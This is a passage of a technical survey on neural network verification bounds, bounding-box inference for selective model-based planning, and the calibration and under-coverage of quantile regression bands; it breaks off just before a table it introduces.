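Affine arithmetic can give tighter bounds than interval arithmetic because it stores every unit's value as a linear expression in the inputs and evaluates it only at the end. Krukowski and colleagues give the example of adding 1 + x + 2y to 1 − x − 2y + z, with all three variables between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives a range of −5 to 9. In affine arithmetic, x and y cancel, leaving 2 + z, which has the correct range of 1 to 3.

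ReLU isn't linear when its input can be either positive or negative, so these methods bound it above and below with straight lines. Faza, Wauters and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the version in CROWN, a widely used method. If the input lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and at least αx, for any α from 0 to 1. For the function 1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), choosing α = ½ gives an upper bound of 1 + (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1.5, compared with 2 from interval arithmetic. Splitting the interval at x = 0 removes the remaining error, because ReLU(x) is exactly 0 on one side and exactly x on the other, so the bound is 1 on both.

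Repeated cutting of this kind is called branch and bound. It can make the answer exact, but with k units whose inputs may have either sign, it can produce as many as 2ᵏ pieces. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) describes another method, which solves an optimization problem for each limit of each unit and can account for dependencies between units.

In *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) distinguish complete verifiers, which can find a network's exact limits over a region, from incomplete ones, whose limits are valid but may be loose. Exact verification is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network. An annual competition tests how it performs in practice. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on eight teams in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*,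 and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compare thirteen tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In both years, the best tools combined linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors.

Each task asks whether a network's output can violate some condition anywhere in a region. These are the best results on four of the 2026 task sets:

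| Networks | Tasks | Solved by the best tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 5 inputs and 300 units | 186 | 100% |
| Safety checks for control problems with 2 to 6 state variables | 12 | 100% |
| Photo classifiers with 17 to 19 convolutional layers | 200 | 80% |
| Image classifiers, tasks chosen to span all difficulties | 60 | 63% |

The last row makes verification look worse than it usually is, because the organizers drew 18 of the 60 competition tasks from those the strongest tool had failed to solve. They had first run that tool on 60,000 tasks, of which 2,994 (5%) were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

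The first two rows are closer to planning. Three tools solved all the collision-avoidance tasks within about two minutes each, though some of the original attempts on those networks took days or never finished. In the control problems, the region is the entire state space rather than a tiny neighbourhood of one photo. A quantile network with 64 hidden units is smaller than the collision-avoidance networks, so exact region bounds for it can probably be computed.

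The competition gave no credit for speed, but a planning agent may need a bound at every simulated step. A tool that only checks whether the high quantile can exceed a threshold must also be run repeatedly to find the maximum. About ten runs narrow the range a thousandfold.

Software proofs can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the thirteen tools had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample. The winning tool had one, and an early prototype had 955.

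### The coverage that a region bound guarantees

Suppose that the quantiles are exact, and let x be any input in the box. By definition q_0.95(x) is no higher than U(B), so every outcome at or below q_0.95(x) is also at or below U(B). Therefore

P(Y ≤ U(B) | X = x) ≥ P(Y ≤ q_0.95(x) | X = x) ≥ 0.95.

By the same argument at the lower end, the outcome falls below L(B) with probability at most 0.05, so the region band contains it with probability at least 0.90. This guarantee holds for each input in the box separately, so it doesn't depend on how likely each input is, even if an opponent picks the worst one before the outcome occurs. Loose limits also preserve the guarantee, because raising U(B) can only raise the coverage.

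With the broken gauge, the bound of 3.32 metres covers every dry day and 95% of storm days, but on dry evenings it is 1.94 metres higher than it needs to be.

The guarantee applies to a single outcome. If ten storm days are independent, the water stays at or below 3.32 metres on all of them with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For a hundred storm days, the probability is about 0.6%. So U(B) does not bound the highest water level of a decade, even though it holds for each day at the stated rate.

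The same arithmetic applies to a state described by several numbers. Ten independent variables, each with exactly 90% coverage, all fall inside their bands at once 35% of the time. The guarantee also weakens with each simulated step. If each box contains the true state with probability at least 0.9 whenever the box before it did, the probability that five boxes in a row all contain it is guaranteed to be at least 0.9⁵, or 59%. The actual probability may be higher, since a region band is usually wider than it needs to be for any one input.

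The guarantee can fail completely when the quantiles are learned. The earlier straight-line model for x² predicted a 95% quantile of 0.9025 at every input. Between x = 0.96 and x = 1, every outcome is above 0.92, so the region bound of 0.9025 covers none of them. A better verifier would not change the bound, because interval arithmetic is already exact for this model.

Errors from limited data affect the bound differently. If the estimates are right on average at each input but noisy, the maximum over a box tends to fall where the estimate is too high, so U(B) is on average correct or too high. This helps only where there are data, and a larger box is more likely to extend beyond the records, where the learned quantiles can err in either direction. Jeary and colleagues run a verifier on both quantile outputs and calibrate on held-out data, which gives a guarantee for learned quantiles, though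 again for one outcome at a time.

### Other ways to bound a region

The simplest alternative is to draw inputs at random from the box, run the network on each, and keep the highest 95% quantile and the lowest 5% quantile. No sampled value can exceed the network's maximum, so sampling usually underestimates it.

The shortfall depends heavily on the number of inputs. Suppose the high quantile comes close to its peak only in one corner of the box, within a tenth of the box's length along each side. With two inputs, that corner is 1% of the box, and a thousand random samples will almost certainly hit it. With six inputs, it is a millionth of the box, and a thousand samples will miss it 99.9% of the time. An optimizer does better than random draws, but its result can also fall short of the maximum. Sampling is still useful alongside interval arithmetic, because the network's true maximum must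 lie between the two results. If they are close, there is no need for a verifier that needs heavy computation.

For a model that predicts averages, Talvitie and colleagues suggest a method that doesn't use quantiles. It adds the largest observed error to the model's upper output bound and the most negative one to the lower. In the x² example, the best constant prediction of the average is 1/3, and with enough data the extreme errors approach 2/3 and −1/3. The outcome bound is then 0 to 1, which is correct, whereas the quantile band misses the top. But the method uses the same extreme errors for every input, which can make the bound too wide. If the river model predicts 1.2 metres before a dry day and 2.6 before a storm, and the largest error is about 0.8 metres, the upper bound for dry days becomes 2.0 metres, although the water never exceeds 1.4 on those days. Storing the extremes separately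 for different parts of the input space reduces this problem.

A regression tree is easy to bound over a box of inputs. It splits the inputs by thresholds, such as whether more than 20 millimetres of rain fell, until each case ends in a leaf. Talvitie and colleagues stored the highest and lowest observed outcome in each leaf. To bound a box, the procedure follows both branches wherever the box straddles a threshold and takes the extremes over all the leaves it reaches. The limits don't pass through layers of weighted sums, so they don't get looser at each layer.

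The stored maximum is less reliable in leaves with few outcomes. If n past outcomes and the next one are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the next one exceeds all n with probability 1/(n + 1). In a leaf with 200 storm days, the stored maximum is about 1 centimetre below the true limit of 3.40 metres, and a new storm day has a 0.5% chance of exceeding it. With five storm days, the stored maximum averages 3.13 metres, which is below the correct 95% quantile, and a new storm day has a one in six chance of exceeding it. A faulty reading can also distort a stored extreme permanently, whereas a quantile can recover as more data arrive.

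Faza and colleagues skip the search over the box and train networks to map an input interval to an output interval. The simplest version takes each variable's lower and upper limits as inputs and returns a lower and upper limit for the output. Its loss is the squared error of each output limit plus a penalty if the lower one exceeds the upper. Other versions compute the limits with interval arithmetic or CROWN and fit them to the training intervals, or replace each weight with an interval.

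Faza and colleagues tested these on a slightly noisy curve with known output intervals. The table gives averages over ten runs with 25 training intervals. Coverage here means the share of the true interval that the predicted interval overlaps, not the share of outcomes inside it.

| Method | Width relative to the true interval | Share of the true interval covered | Prediction time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
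| Interval limits as inputs | 1.06 | 89% | 0.08 s |
| Interval arithmetic in training | 1.00 | 84% | 0.001 s |
| CROWN in training | 0.93 | 71% | 0.02 s |
| Intervals as weights | 1.07 | 89% | 0.2 s |
| Optimizer search on an ordinary network | 0.48 | 47% | 218 s |

The speed advantage of about a thousandfold or more is real, but the optimizer's poor coverage is weak evidence about how well searching works. Faza and colleagues trained the ordinary network on the midpoints of the intervals, so it predicted an average and left out the noise. The optimizer therefore bounded the network's output, but they judged the result as a bound on outcomes.

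On a harder problem, a differential equation with 100 input values, interval arithmetic gave intervals twice as wide as the true ones, even with 500 training examples. They still covered only 69% of the true intervals, so they were partly in the wrong place. CROWN's intervals were 8% too wide and covered 90%.

Direct prediction gives up the guarantees of interval arithmetic. In the plain version with two inputs per variable, a larger box need not produce a wider interval, and the output need not contain the network's prediction for a smaller box inside it. The method also needs pairs of input and output intervals, which are rare, so Faza and colleagues also built artificial intervals from ordinary data points. The town could do something similar by grouping evenings with similar readings, but the highest water in a group of five evenings would fall short of the highest possible, just as it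 does in a small leaf.

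## Planning with region bounds: the bounding-box experiments

In bounding-box inference, a method from Talvitie and colleagues, a network trained on the pinball loss predicts two quantiles, interval arithmetic extends them to a box of states, and a learning agent treats the results as the largest and smallest possible outcomes. The agent uses the distance between these bounds to decide how far to trust its simulation. If the bounds are too wide, the agent neglects a model that could have helped, and if they are too narrow, it learns from simulated events that would never happen.

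### Learning from simulated steps

The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. Later rewards count less, by a discount factor γ per step. Ordinary Q-learning improves this estimate from one real step at a time. The agent acts, receives a reward r₁, arrives in state s₁, and moves Q(s, a) a little towards the target

G₁ = r₁ + γ · max Q(s₁, a′),

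where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s₁.

Model-based value expansion continues from s₁ in simulation. The learned model predicts the reward and the next state for the action that currently has the highest estimated value, then does the same from the predicted state, up to some horizon h. Each simulated step gives another target:

G_i = r₁ + γ r̂₂ + … + γ^(i−1) r̂_i + γ^i · max Q(ŝ_i, a′).

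Targets with more steps spread news of a distant reward faster, but they depend on more predictions. The plain method averages all h targets with equal weights. Selective planning gives each target a weight that falls with its uncertainty u_i:

w_i = exp(−u_i / T) / Σ_j exp(−u_j / T).

The first target contains no simulated step, so u₁ is 0. The temperature T sets how strictly the agent treats uncertainty. A very high T gives the plain average, and a T near 0 gives Q-learning.

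Suppose four of the five targets are simulated, each with an estimated uncertainty of 1. With T = 1, the simulated targets receive 60% of the total weight. If their estimated uncertainty doubles to 2, their share falls to 35%. With T = 0.1 and an uncertainty of 1, their share is 0.02%.

### From a box of states to a range of targets

Bounding-box inference obtains u_i from a second simulation, which tracks a whole box of states instead of one predicted state:

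1. Start from the real state s₁, which is a box of zero width.
2. Find the highest and lowest value of Q over the box for each action. Keep every action whose highest value is at least as large as the best of the lowest values, because it could be the best choice somewhere in the box.
3. Bound the reward and each variable of the next state over the box and the remaining actions. The bounds on the state variables form the next box.
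4. Repeat up to the horizon.
5. At each horizon, compute an upper target from the highest rewards and values, and a lower target from the lowest. The uncertainty u_i is the difference between them.

For example, if going left is worth between 1 and 2 and going right between 1.5 and 4, the agent keeps both actions. If left were worth at most 1.4, the agent would drop it, because right would be worth at least 1.5.

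Step 2 needs only an output bound. Step 3 needs an outcome bound, which the neural version gets from its two quantile outputs.

The bounds affect only the weights, while the targets G_i still come from the model's average predictions. The uncertainty is about the target, not the state, so a state variable can be completely unpredictable without widening the range of targets, as long as neither the rewards nor Q depend on it.

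### Go-Right, a task built to mislead a planner

Talvitie and colleagues designed a task, Go-Right, in which a reasonable model makes a damaging mistake. The agent starts at the left end of a hallway, ten steps from a prize at the right end. It loses 1 point for each move right, and moves left have no reward or penalty. A status light changes between three intensities. If the light is at full intensity when the agent arrives, the agent wins the prize, and each further move right earns 3 points until the agent leaves. Two prize lights come on together to show a win. With γ = 0.9, an agent that arrives at the right moment earns a discounted total of about 3.9 points, so the trip is worthwhile even though the first ten rewards are negative.

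Go-Right is deterministic, but the next intensity of its status light depends on the last two intensities, and the model receives only the current one. Given the current intensity alone, each of the three intensities is equally likely to come next. This uncertainty comes entirely from model inadequacy. Talvitie and colleagues first hand-coded the best models possible under this limit, so that training errors could not affect the result.

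A model that predicts averages gives each prize light an intensity of ⅓ on arrival, a value that never occurs in the real task. The agent's table of values treats any intensity below one half as off, so the simulated agent never wins. With a horizon of five steps, the real agent never learned to go right. A horizon of two, which includes a single simulated step, worked only slightly better and still failed. Q-learning, which uses no model, learned a good policy.

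A sampling model turns each prize light on independently with probability ⅓, so both come on with probability 1/9, but the true frequency is ⅓. Agents that planned with these samples without checking their reliability also failed.

### Why variance fails with ten lights

Abbas and colleagues had measured uncertainty by adding up the predicted variances of all the state variables. In Go-Right, the status light looks random at every step, so this sum is high even where the light does not affect the value of the next moves. With the best T, the agent did no better than Q-learning, because it hardly used its model.

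A more direct measure is the variance of the targets from several continuations simulated from the same real step. Talvitie and colleagues tried 10 and 40 samples. In Go-Right, this measure let the agent use the model effectively, and 40 samples worked better than 10.

They then added eight more prize lights. The task is the same, since all the lights still come on together when the agent wins. But the sampling model draws each light independently, so it turns on all ten with probability 1/3¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049. The table shows the effect when the agent reaches the prize. D is the amount by which a win raises the target, and the calculation ignores other differences between samples.

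| | 2 prize lights | 10 prize lights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's probability of a win | 1/9 | 1/59,049 |
| Error in the average target | 0.22 D | 0.33 D |
| Variance of the target | 0.099 D² | 0.000017 D² |
| Difference between largest and smallest target | D | D |
| Chance that 10 samples include a win | 69% | 0.02% |
| Chance that 40 samples include a win | 99% | 0.07% |

The error grows while the variance almost disappears. Each further light would divide the model's probability of a win by three again, so adding lights can make the variance arbitrarily small without improving the model. In the ten-light task, both variance agents did worse than Q-learning. Using the range of the 40 sampled targets instead of their variance helped, but the results still fell short of Q-learning because the samples often missed an extreme.

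Bounding-box inference doesn't sample. Each light can be on or off on arrival, so the box includes the state with all ten on, whatever its probability under the model. The agent did as well with ten lights as with two. The box also contains 1,022 other combinations that never occur on arrival, because the real lights are either all on or all off. These impossible states can only widen the range of targets.

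An agent could also succeed in Go-Right by overrating the move to the right. Talvitie and colleagues tested for this by lowering γ to 0.85. Even a perfectly timed trip then has a discounted total of about −1.4 points, so the agent should always go left. All the selective agents learned to go left.

### Learned models: trees and quantile networks

The hand-coded model had exact limits, while the learned versions estimated them from data the agent collected by moving at random. Each state variable and the reward had a separate model, for a total of 5 models with two prize lights and 13 with ten.

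The regression trees took their bounds from the smallest and largest outcomes stored in their leaves. For the sampling methods, the trees drew outcomes from a normal distribution with the leaf's mean and variance.

Each neural network had one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units and three outputs, for the mean, the 5% quantile and the 95% quantile. The three losses had equal weight, and training took one step, on a batch of four past transitions, for every four steps in the environment. The sampling methods used implicit quantile networks. Each method ran in 50 independent trials.

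Although the losses have equal weights, they may not influence the shared hidden layer equally. If the mean's loss was the usual squared error, its gradient grows with the size of the error, while the gradient of a pinball loss never exceeds 0.95 in size. The status light takes the values 0, 5 and 10, so errors of several units are common, and the mean probably shaped that network's hidden layer more than the quantiles did.

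All the selective agents with trees beat Q-learning in the two-light task, and the variance of 40 samples worked slightly better than the bounding box. With neural networks, the bounding box reliably beat Q-learning in both tasks. The ten-light task separated the methods:

| Model | Bounding box | Range of 40 samples | Variance of 40 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-coded | better than Q-learning | worse | worse |
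| Regression trees | better than Q-learning | failed | failed |
| Neural networks | better than Q-learning, but by less | performed well | performed well |

The last row surprised Talvitie and colleagues, who had expected sampling to fail there too. Their explanation is that the neural model's errors happened to be easy to detect. The model generally failed to learn that the prize lights can come on, so in about a third of its samples the agent arrived with the status light at full intensity and the prize lights off. This state hardly ever occurs, and its value had stayed near its initial value of zero. In the other samples the agent arrived in familiar states with fairly high values, so the targets had high variance. The trees and the hand-coded model mostly predicted that some of the ten lights were on and others off. These states all had values near zero, so the targets varied little and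 the agent relied on them.

This explanation fits the results, but Talvitie and colleagues came up with it after seeing them. It also suggests that whether sampling works depends on luck, since a network with a different error could have produced targets that agreed.

Even a neural network that received the status light's last two intensities, and could in principle predict everything, performed poorly in both tasks. So the networks' errors came not only from missing information but also from learning errors, which a quantile band doesn't reliably show.

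### When a quantile can replace the maximum

Replacing the maximum with the 95% quantile works in Go-Right because the agent wins often enough. Each prize light comes on in a third of arrivals, which is more than 5%, so the correct 95% quantile for that light is "on" and the correct 5% quantile is "off". Adding lights doesn't change this, because each light has its own model. But if the agent won on only one arrival in 30, the correct 95% quantile would be "off" for every light, and the box would leave out the prize without any sign of the omission. A tree that stores extremes would include the prize after a single win in the right leaf.

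So the quantile version is sensitive to the probability of each light, but not to how the model combines the probabilities of several lights. A network also has to distinguish the moment of arrival from other steps. An agent that moves at random spends about an eleventh of its time in each position, moves right half the time, and finds the light at full intensity a third of the time, so it wins on about one step in 66, or 1.5%. This is well below the 5% of outcomes above a 95% quantile, so a network that didn't distinguish arrival from other steps would learn a 95% quantile of "off". Talvitie and colleagues saw this kind of failure in the neural models' predictions of the prize lights, but they don't report whether the quantile outputs had it too.

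### How wide the neural bounds were

Talvitie and colleagues found that the neural bounding box estimated more uncertainty than the hand-coded model, which probably explains why it gained less with ten lights. Too much uncertainty gives simulated targets too little weight and makes the agent behave more like Q-learning. To measure the excess, they took the median difference in uncertainty over all simulated steps in an episode and averaged it over the trials.

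The published median pools all the simulated steps, so it can't separate the cause they suspect, interval arithmetic, from the possibility that the quantile outputs were already too far apart. Measuring the excess at each step could separate them. The first step starts from a single real state, where interval arithmetic is exact, so any excess there must come from the quantiles. Excess that appears only at later steps would point to interval arithmetic or to the growth of the box.

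The reference in this comparison is also a bounding-box estimate and can be too wide, so the result measures excess over an ideal version of the same method, not over the true range. For the variance method, the comparison subtracts a range from a variance, and these have different units. Its finding that this method is overconfident therefore gives little information about the size of the error.

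The choice of T could hide some of the excess. Talvitie and colleagues chose T and the learning rate for each method and task by running ten trials of every combination of five T values, from 0.001 to 10, and four learning rates. The weights depend only on u_i / T, so if every range were ten times too wide, a T ten times as high would cancel the error. For the neural bounding box, the selected T rose from 0.1 with two lights to 1 with ten, as expected if the ranges had grown. But this is weak evidence, because the selected T for the hand-coded model fell even though its ranges had not changed. Tuning can only correct an excess that is the same everywhere, so it can't help if the bounds are too wide in states where the model is right but not in those where it is wrong.

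The paper doesn't report coverage for the quantile outputs, either at single states or over boxes, so we don't know how often a real next state fell outside its band. The reward curves don't show this, because good rewards require only a rough ranking of situations by reliability, which a band with poor coverage can provide. The median range was too wide, but the range at the one decisive step, the arrival at the prize, could still have been too narrow.

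### A robot arm with and without a distraction

Go-Right was built to expose a particular failure, but Talvitie and colleagues also tested the methods on Acrobot, a standard control problem. The agent must swing the tip of a two-part arm up to the height of its upper joint while controlling only one of the joints, and it loses 1 point per step until it succeeds. A variant called Distractrobot adds one variable to the state that takes a random value at every step and has no effect. The agent now followed its own policy while learning, so its plans also affected which data it collected.

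To keep the models inadequate, the researchers limited trees to 100 leaves and networks to 8 hidden units. Agents that trusted these models without selection did worse than Q-learning. The selective agents mostly avoided this harm, but the gains were modest:

- In Acrobot, the bounding box did about as well as Q-learning with both kinds of model. With trees, the summed variance of Abbas and colleagues did best, for reasons that Talvitie and colleagues couldn't identify. With networks, the variance of sampled targets led to fast learning, while their range did worse than the other selective methods.
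- In Distractrobot, the selective agents learned faster than Q-learning with both kinds of model. With networks, the methods based on ranges did notably better than those based on variances.

The extra variable is a fair test of measuring uncertainty in targets because it makes every state prediction uncertain without making any decision harder. However, the agent's value function has to learn to ignore the variable, and until it does, the variable also widens the range of targets.

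### Whether model uncertainty is a useful signal

Talvitie and colleagues name several limits of their method. The bounds may be learned from too little data or generalize badly. Because their experiments concentrated on model inadequacy, they want to add a way of detecting scarce data. The box lets all state variables reach their extremes together. The range of a target is also a proxy for what matters, because some errors are harmless, such as one that makes the agent take a larger step in the right direction.

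Later studies of uncertainty in planning mostly use the disagreement among several trained models, not the width of a quantile band. The most optimistic is *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, by Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026). Their agents stop a simulation when disagreement at one step passes a threshold, or when the information lost over the steps so far becomes too large. With this method, a small one-wheeled robot learned to race from 11 minutes of real driving and substantially outperformed a conventional controller. Frauenknecht and colleagues assume a model with sufficient capacity, so they don't address the model inadequacy that Talvitie and colleagues wanted to detect. More capacity wouldn't have helped the hand-coded model in Go-Right, because it lacked an input.

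Even with a large model, disagreement can fall while the simulation's errors grow. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn a compressed state from camera images, on four simulated control tasks. When simulations started from unfamiliar states, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to normal levels, while the distance between the simulated and true body positions kept growing. The simulations had drifted back to familiar states that the real system had not reached. The models also overestimated rewards.

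A quantile band computed along a single simulated path would have the same weakness, because it depends only on the current simulated state. A box offers some protection because it carries earlier uncertainty forward. But if the model maps a wide range of states to a narrow set of familiar ones, the box will shrink too.

How an agent uses the signal may matter as much as the signal itself. In *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026), a simulated robot with a laser range sensor had to cross an arena with fixed and moving obstacles. Adding a penalty for model uncertainty to its planner raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%. With 200 episodes per setting, that rise is less than two standard errors if the episodes are independent, so it is safer to conclude only that the penalty didn't help. The uncertainty correlated weakly with closeness to obstacles (0.11). Near moving obstacles the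 correlation was slightly negative, because their motion was easy to predict once the robot had seen them. A penalty based on the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle cut collisions to 1%, though it used the obstacles' positions directly.

The models in Wang's experiment were well calibrated, so better coverage alone would not have solved the problem. Wang limits the claim to tasks with hidden information and sudden costs, and Go-Right has both. However, selective planning uses uncertainty only to weight targets, so it doesn't directly reward the agent for seeking predictable places. A range of targets would also include the cost of a collision if the box reached an obstacle and the reward model recognized it. It is unclear whether this would make bounding-box inference better at warning of collisions.

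*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) also tested a penalty on uncertain predictions, using an agent trained only on recorded data. The penalty was not enough to make the agent safe, but without it the agent learned no meaningful behaviour, mainly because it overestimated the value of its actions.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, also trained on recorded data but used disagreement as a cut-off instead of a penalty. Their agent matched leading cautious methods across 33 datasets, often using simulations of 64 to 512 steps. Versions with short simulations failed because they relied too heavily on overestimated values.

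This result qualifies the advice to err on the side of wide bounds. Talvitie and colleagues reason that, at worst, too much uncertainty makes the agent use its model less. That holds in their experiments, where an agent that ignores its model can still learn from new real experience. An agent with only recorded data can't correct its values this way, so bounds that cut simulations short can do real harm.

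Better uncertainty estimates may also help little if planning itself has little to add. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024) gave agents the true dynamics of their environments instead of a learned model. The agents needed only slightly less experience to learn, and each additional simulated step helped less than the one before or even made performance worse. A perfect model did speed up learning considerably in Go-Right, where several simulated steps help to reach a distant reward. The near-ties with Q-learning in Acrobot may therefore reflect how little any selective method could gain there, as well as flaws in the bounds. Similarly, in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), a model of a four-legged robot stayed coherent for 160 simulated steps, while a standard version broke down after 32, yet policies trained in the two models showed no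 clear difference.

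## How often the learned bands contain the outcome

The planning experiments did not measure how often the real next state fell inside its predicted band. Other researchers have measured this for networks trained on the pinball loss and for related models, on data ranging from bike rentals to particle collisions. The most common fault they report is that the bands are too narrow. This problem is worst for flexible networks trained on few examples, and a network whose coverage is right on average can still fail almost completely where it has little data.

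### Measuring coverage

The basic check is to hold back some data during training, predict a band for each held-back input, and count the outcomes that fall inside. If the true coverage is 90%, the share measured on 400 outcomes has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. High quantiles are harder to check because few outcomes exceed them. Out of 400 outcomes, an average of four exceed a correct 99% quantile and eight exceed one that really covers 98%, so a count of six would be plausible for either.

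Coverage at a single level can be right by luck. A reliability curve plots measured against nominal coverage at many levels, and a model with correct coverage at all of them follows the diagonal. *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* shows such curves for networks that predict 49 quantiles, the median and 24 pairs around it. The average distance from the diagonal gives a single number, the probabilistic calibration error:

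calibration error = average over the levels τ of | share of outcomes at or below q̂_τ(x) − τ |.

*Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks* checks its quantiles with a histogram instead. Its networks predict 19 quantiles in steps of 0.05, which divide the possible outcomes into 20 bins that should each receive 5% of the real outcomes. Too many outcomes land in the first and last bins if the outer quantiles are too close together, and too few if they are too far apart.

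Errors in opposite directions can cancel in all of these measures. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) develops stricter versions for models that forecast many steps ahead. Suppose a 95% quantile covers 99% of tomorrow's outcomes and 91% of those in ten days. The pooled coverage is exactly 95%, but averaging the sizes of the two errors gives 4 points. A still stricter check also groups cases by the predicted value. On days when the model puts the 95% quantile at about 3 metres, the water should stay at or below that height 95% of the time. The paper proves that no refinement can lower the measured error, and in its tests the pooled error was sometimes much smaller than the strictest one.

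Even this check is weaker than conditional coverage. The crude river model passes it because it predicts the same height every day, which puts all days in one group.

A narrow band is an advantage only if it has the right coverage. In *Tight Prediction Intervals Using Expanded Interval Minimization*, Su, Ting and Ansel (2018) stretched or shrank each method's bands by a constant factor until all methods covered the same share of outcomes, then compared the widths. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how often the original bands contained the outcome. For predicting the release years of songs, the best rescaled bands at 90% coverage came from the 50% and 75% quantiles, which, if correct, would contain only a quarter of the outcomes before rescaling.

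### Why a low pinball loss can hide poor coverage

A model with a lower pinball loss does not necessarily have better coverage, even though the loss is smallest at the correct quantile. The table gives the expected loss at τ = 0.95 for three models in the river example. The second model distinguishes dry evenings from storm evenings but has mistakenly learned the 80% quantile of each.

| Model | Coverage | Average pinball loss |
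| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicts 3.00 m every day | 95% | 8.6 cm |
| Knows the weather, predicts 80% quantiles | 80% | 2.2 cm |
| Knows the weather, predicts correct 95% quantiles | 95% | 1.5 cm |

The second model has four times as many exceedances as it should, yet its loss is about a quarter of the first model's. Its predictions follow the weather, which lowers the loss more than the wrong level raises it. The correct model has the lowest loss, but nobody knows the lowest achievable loss for a real dataset, so a loss of 2.2 would not show that anything was wrong.

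Averaging the loss over many levels makes errors in the tails even harder to detect. For a bell curve, the expected loss at the correct 95% quantile is about a quarter of the loss at the median, and at the 99% quantile it is about a fifteenth, so errors near the median dominate the average. Twice the average pinball loss over evenly spaced levels is approximately the continuous ranked probability score, a standard measure for probabilistic forecasts, which therefore has the same weakness. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TabReliBench*, point out that a good score doesn't show how a model balances correct coverage against narrow bands.

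*Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks* compares daily temperature forecasts from quantile networks with those from networks that assume a bell curve, training separate models for each of 1,501 weather stations. The quantile networks scored better at 836 stations, but the difference was statistically significant at only 19. The difference was clearer in the histograms, which were closer to flat for the quantile networks at 278 of 350 stations in North and South America.

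The quantile networks' histograms were consistent with correct quantiles at only 55 of the 350 stations, compared with 11 for the bell-curve networks. These counts probably overstate the problem somewhat. The test treats days as independent, although warm days tend to come in runs, and the networks were trained on data from 1960–2010 but tested on 2016–2020, with no adjustment for long-term trends.

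For satellite measurements of rainfall, 500 test cases were enough for the quantile network to score consistently better than a bell-curve model, which fits such data badly. Beating this weak baseline doesn't establish that the network's quantiles had the right coverage.

### Why quantile regression tends to cover too little

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, found a cause of narrow bands that remains even when the model has the right form. In their setting, the outcome is a weighted sum of d inputs plus noise. The inputs are independent and each follows a bell curve, and the noise does not depend on them. Each true quantile is then a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so linear quantile regression can represent it exactly. There are more examples, n, than inputs.

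Older theory guaranteed that coverage becomes correct when n grows and d stays fixed, but it did not give the direction of the error before that point. Bai and colleagues let n and d grow together, with a small fixed ratio d/n. For any level τ above ½, and whatever the distribution of the noise, the coverage of the learned quantile approaches

coverage ≈ τ − (τ − ½) · d/n.

With ten examples per input, a nominal 90% quantile covers 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.86, or 86%, of new outcomes. A nominal 95% quantile covers 90.5%, so 9.5% of outcomes exceed it instead of 5%. Another 9.5% fall below the nominal 5% quantile, so the band between the two covers about 81% of outcomes instead of 90%.

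Coverage falls short of the target mainly because of errors in the learned slopes, which make the prediction too high at some inputs and too low at others. These errors average out, but they still reduce average coverage. Outcomes get rarer further out, so raising the prediction adds less coverage than lowering it by the same amount removes. Suppose the noise is normally distributed and the predicted 95% quantile is half a standard deviation too low at half of the inputs and half a standard deviation too high at the rest. Coverage is 87.4% where the prediction is too low, a loss of 7.6 points, and 98.4% where it is too high, a gain of 3.4, so the average is 92.9%. This happens because the distribution function is concave above the density's peak, so averaging it over errors in both directions gives less than its value at the correct quantile.

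Bai and colleagues prove that this effect extends beyond their linear model to any method that gets the slopes slightly wrong, provided that the true quantile is linear with a level above 75%, the inputs are symmetric, and the noise is symmetric with a single peak. The shortfall grows at least in proportion to the square of the slope error. This argument depends on the shape of the noise. On storm days every water level up to 3.40 metres is equally likely, so small errors up and down cancel until the prediction rises above 3.40 metres and can gain no more coverage.

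The learned constant also has an error, which can raise or lower coverage depending on the noise. For bell-curve noise, it lowers the quantile further. In the linear setting, though, the two errors always combine to give the formula above, which doesn't depend on the noise.

A rough count of the training points suggests why. With 1,000 examples, 100 inputs and τ = 0.9, the model has about 100 adjustable numbers, so the fitted surface passes exactly through about 100 of the training points. The upward and downward pulls then balance when about 850 of the other points lie below the surface and about 50 above. The 100 points on the surface are there because the fit moved to meet them. If they had been new outcomes, about 90 would have been above the surface and 10 below, since the loss pulls upward nine times as hard as downward. The share of new outcomes below the surface is therefore about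 (850 + 10) / 1,000, or 86%. On the training data, 95% of the outcomes lie on or below the surface, so coverage measured there is about 9 percentage points too high.

In simulations with 100 inputs and between 200 and 5,000 examples, coverage closely matched the full theory. The short formula was accurate at almost every ratio of inputs to examples for τ = 0.8, but only at small ratios for τ = 0.9 and 0.95.

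A linear model with far more inputs than examples can pass through every training point. Bai and colleagues show that, if the noise is symmetric, the standard training algorithm then converges to a model whose predictions lie above about 50% of new outcomes, whatever quantile level the user asked for. A model that fits every noisy outcome is as likely to be too low as too high at a new input.

### Six datasets and four models

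Bai and colleagues then trained models to predict the 90% quantile on six real datasets, covering crime rates, school achievement, bike rentals and three years of medical spending. Each network had two hidden layers of either 64 or 512 units and trained for 1,500 passes through the data. The table shows the average coverage on held-out data over eight runs, with the datasets ordered by the number of training examples per input feature.

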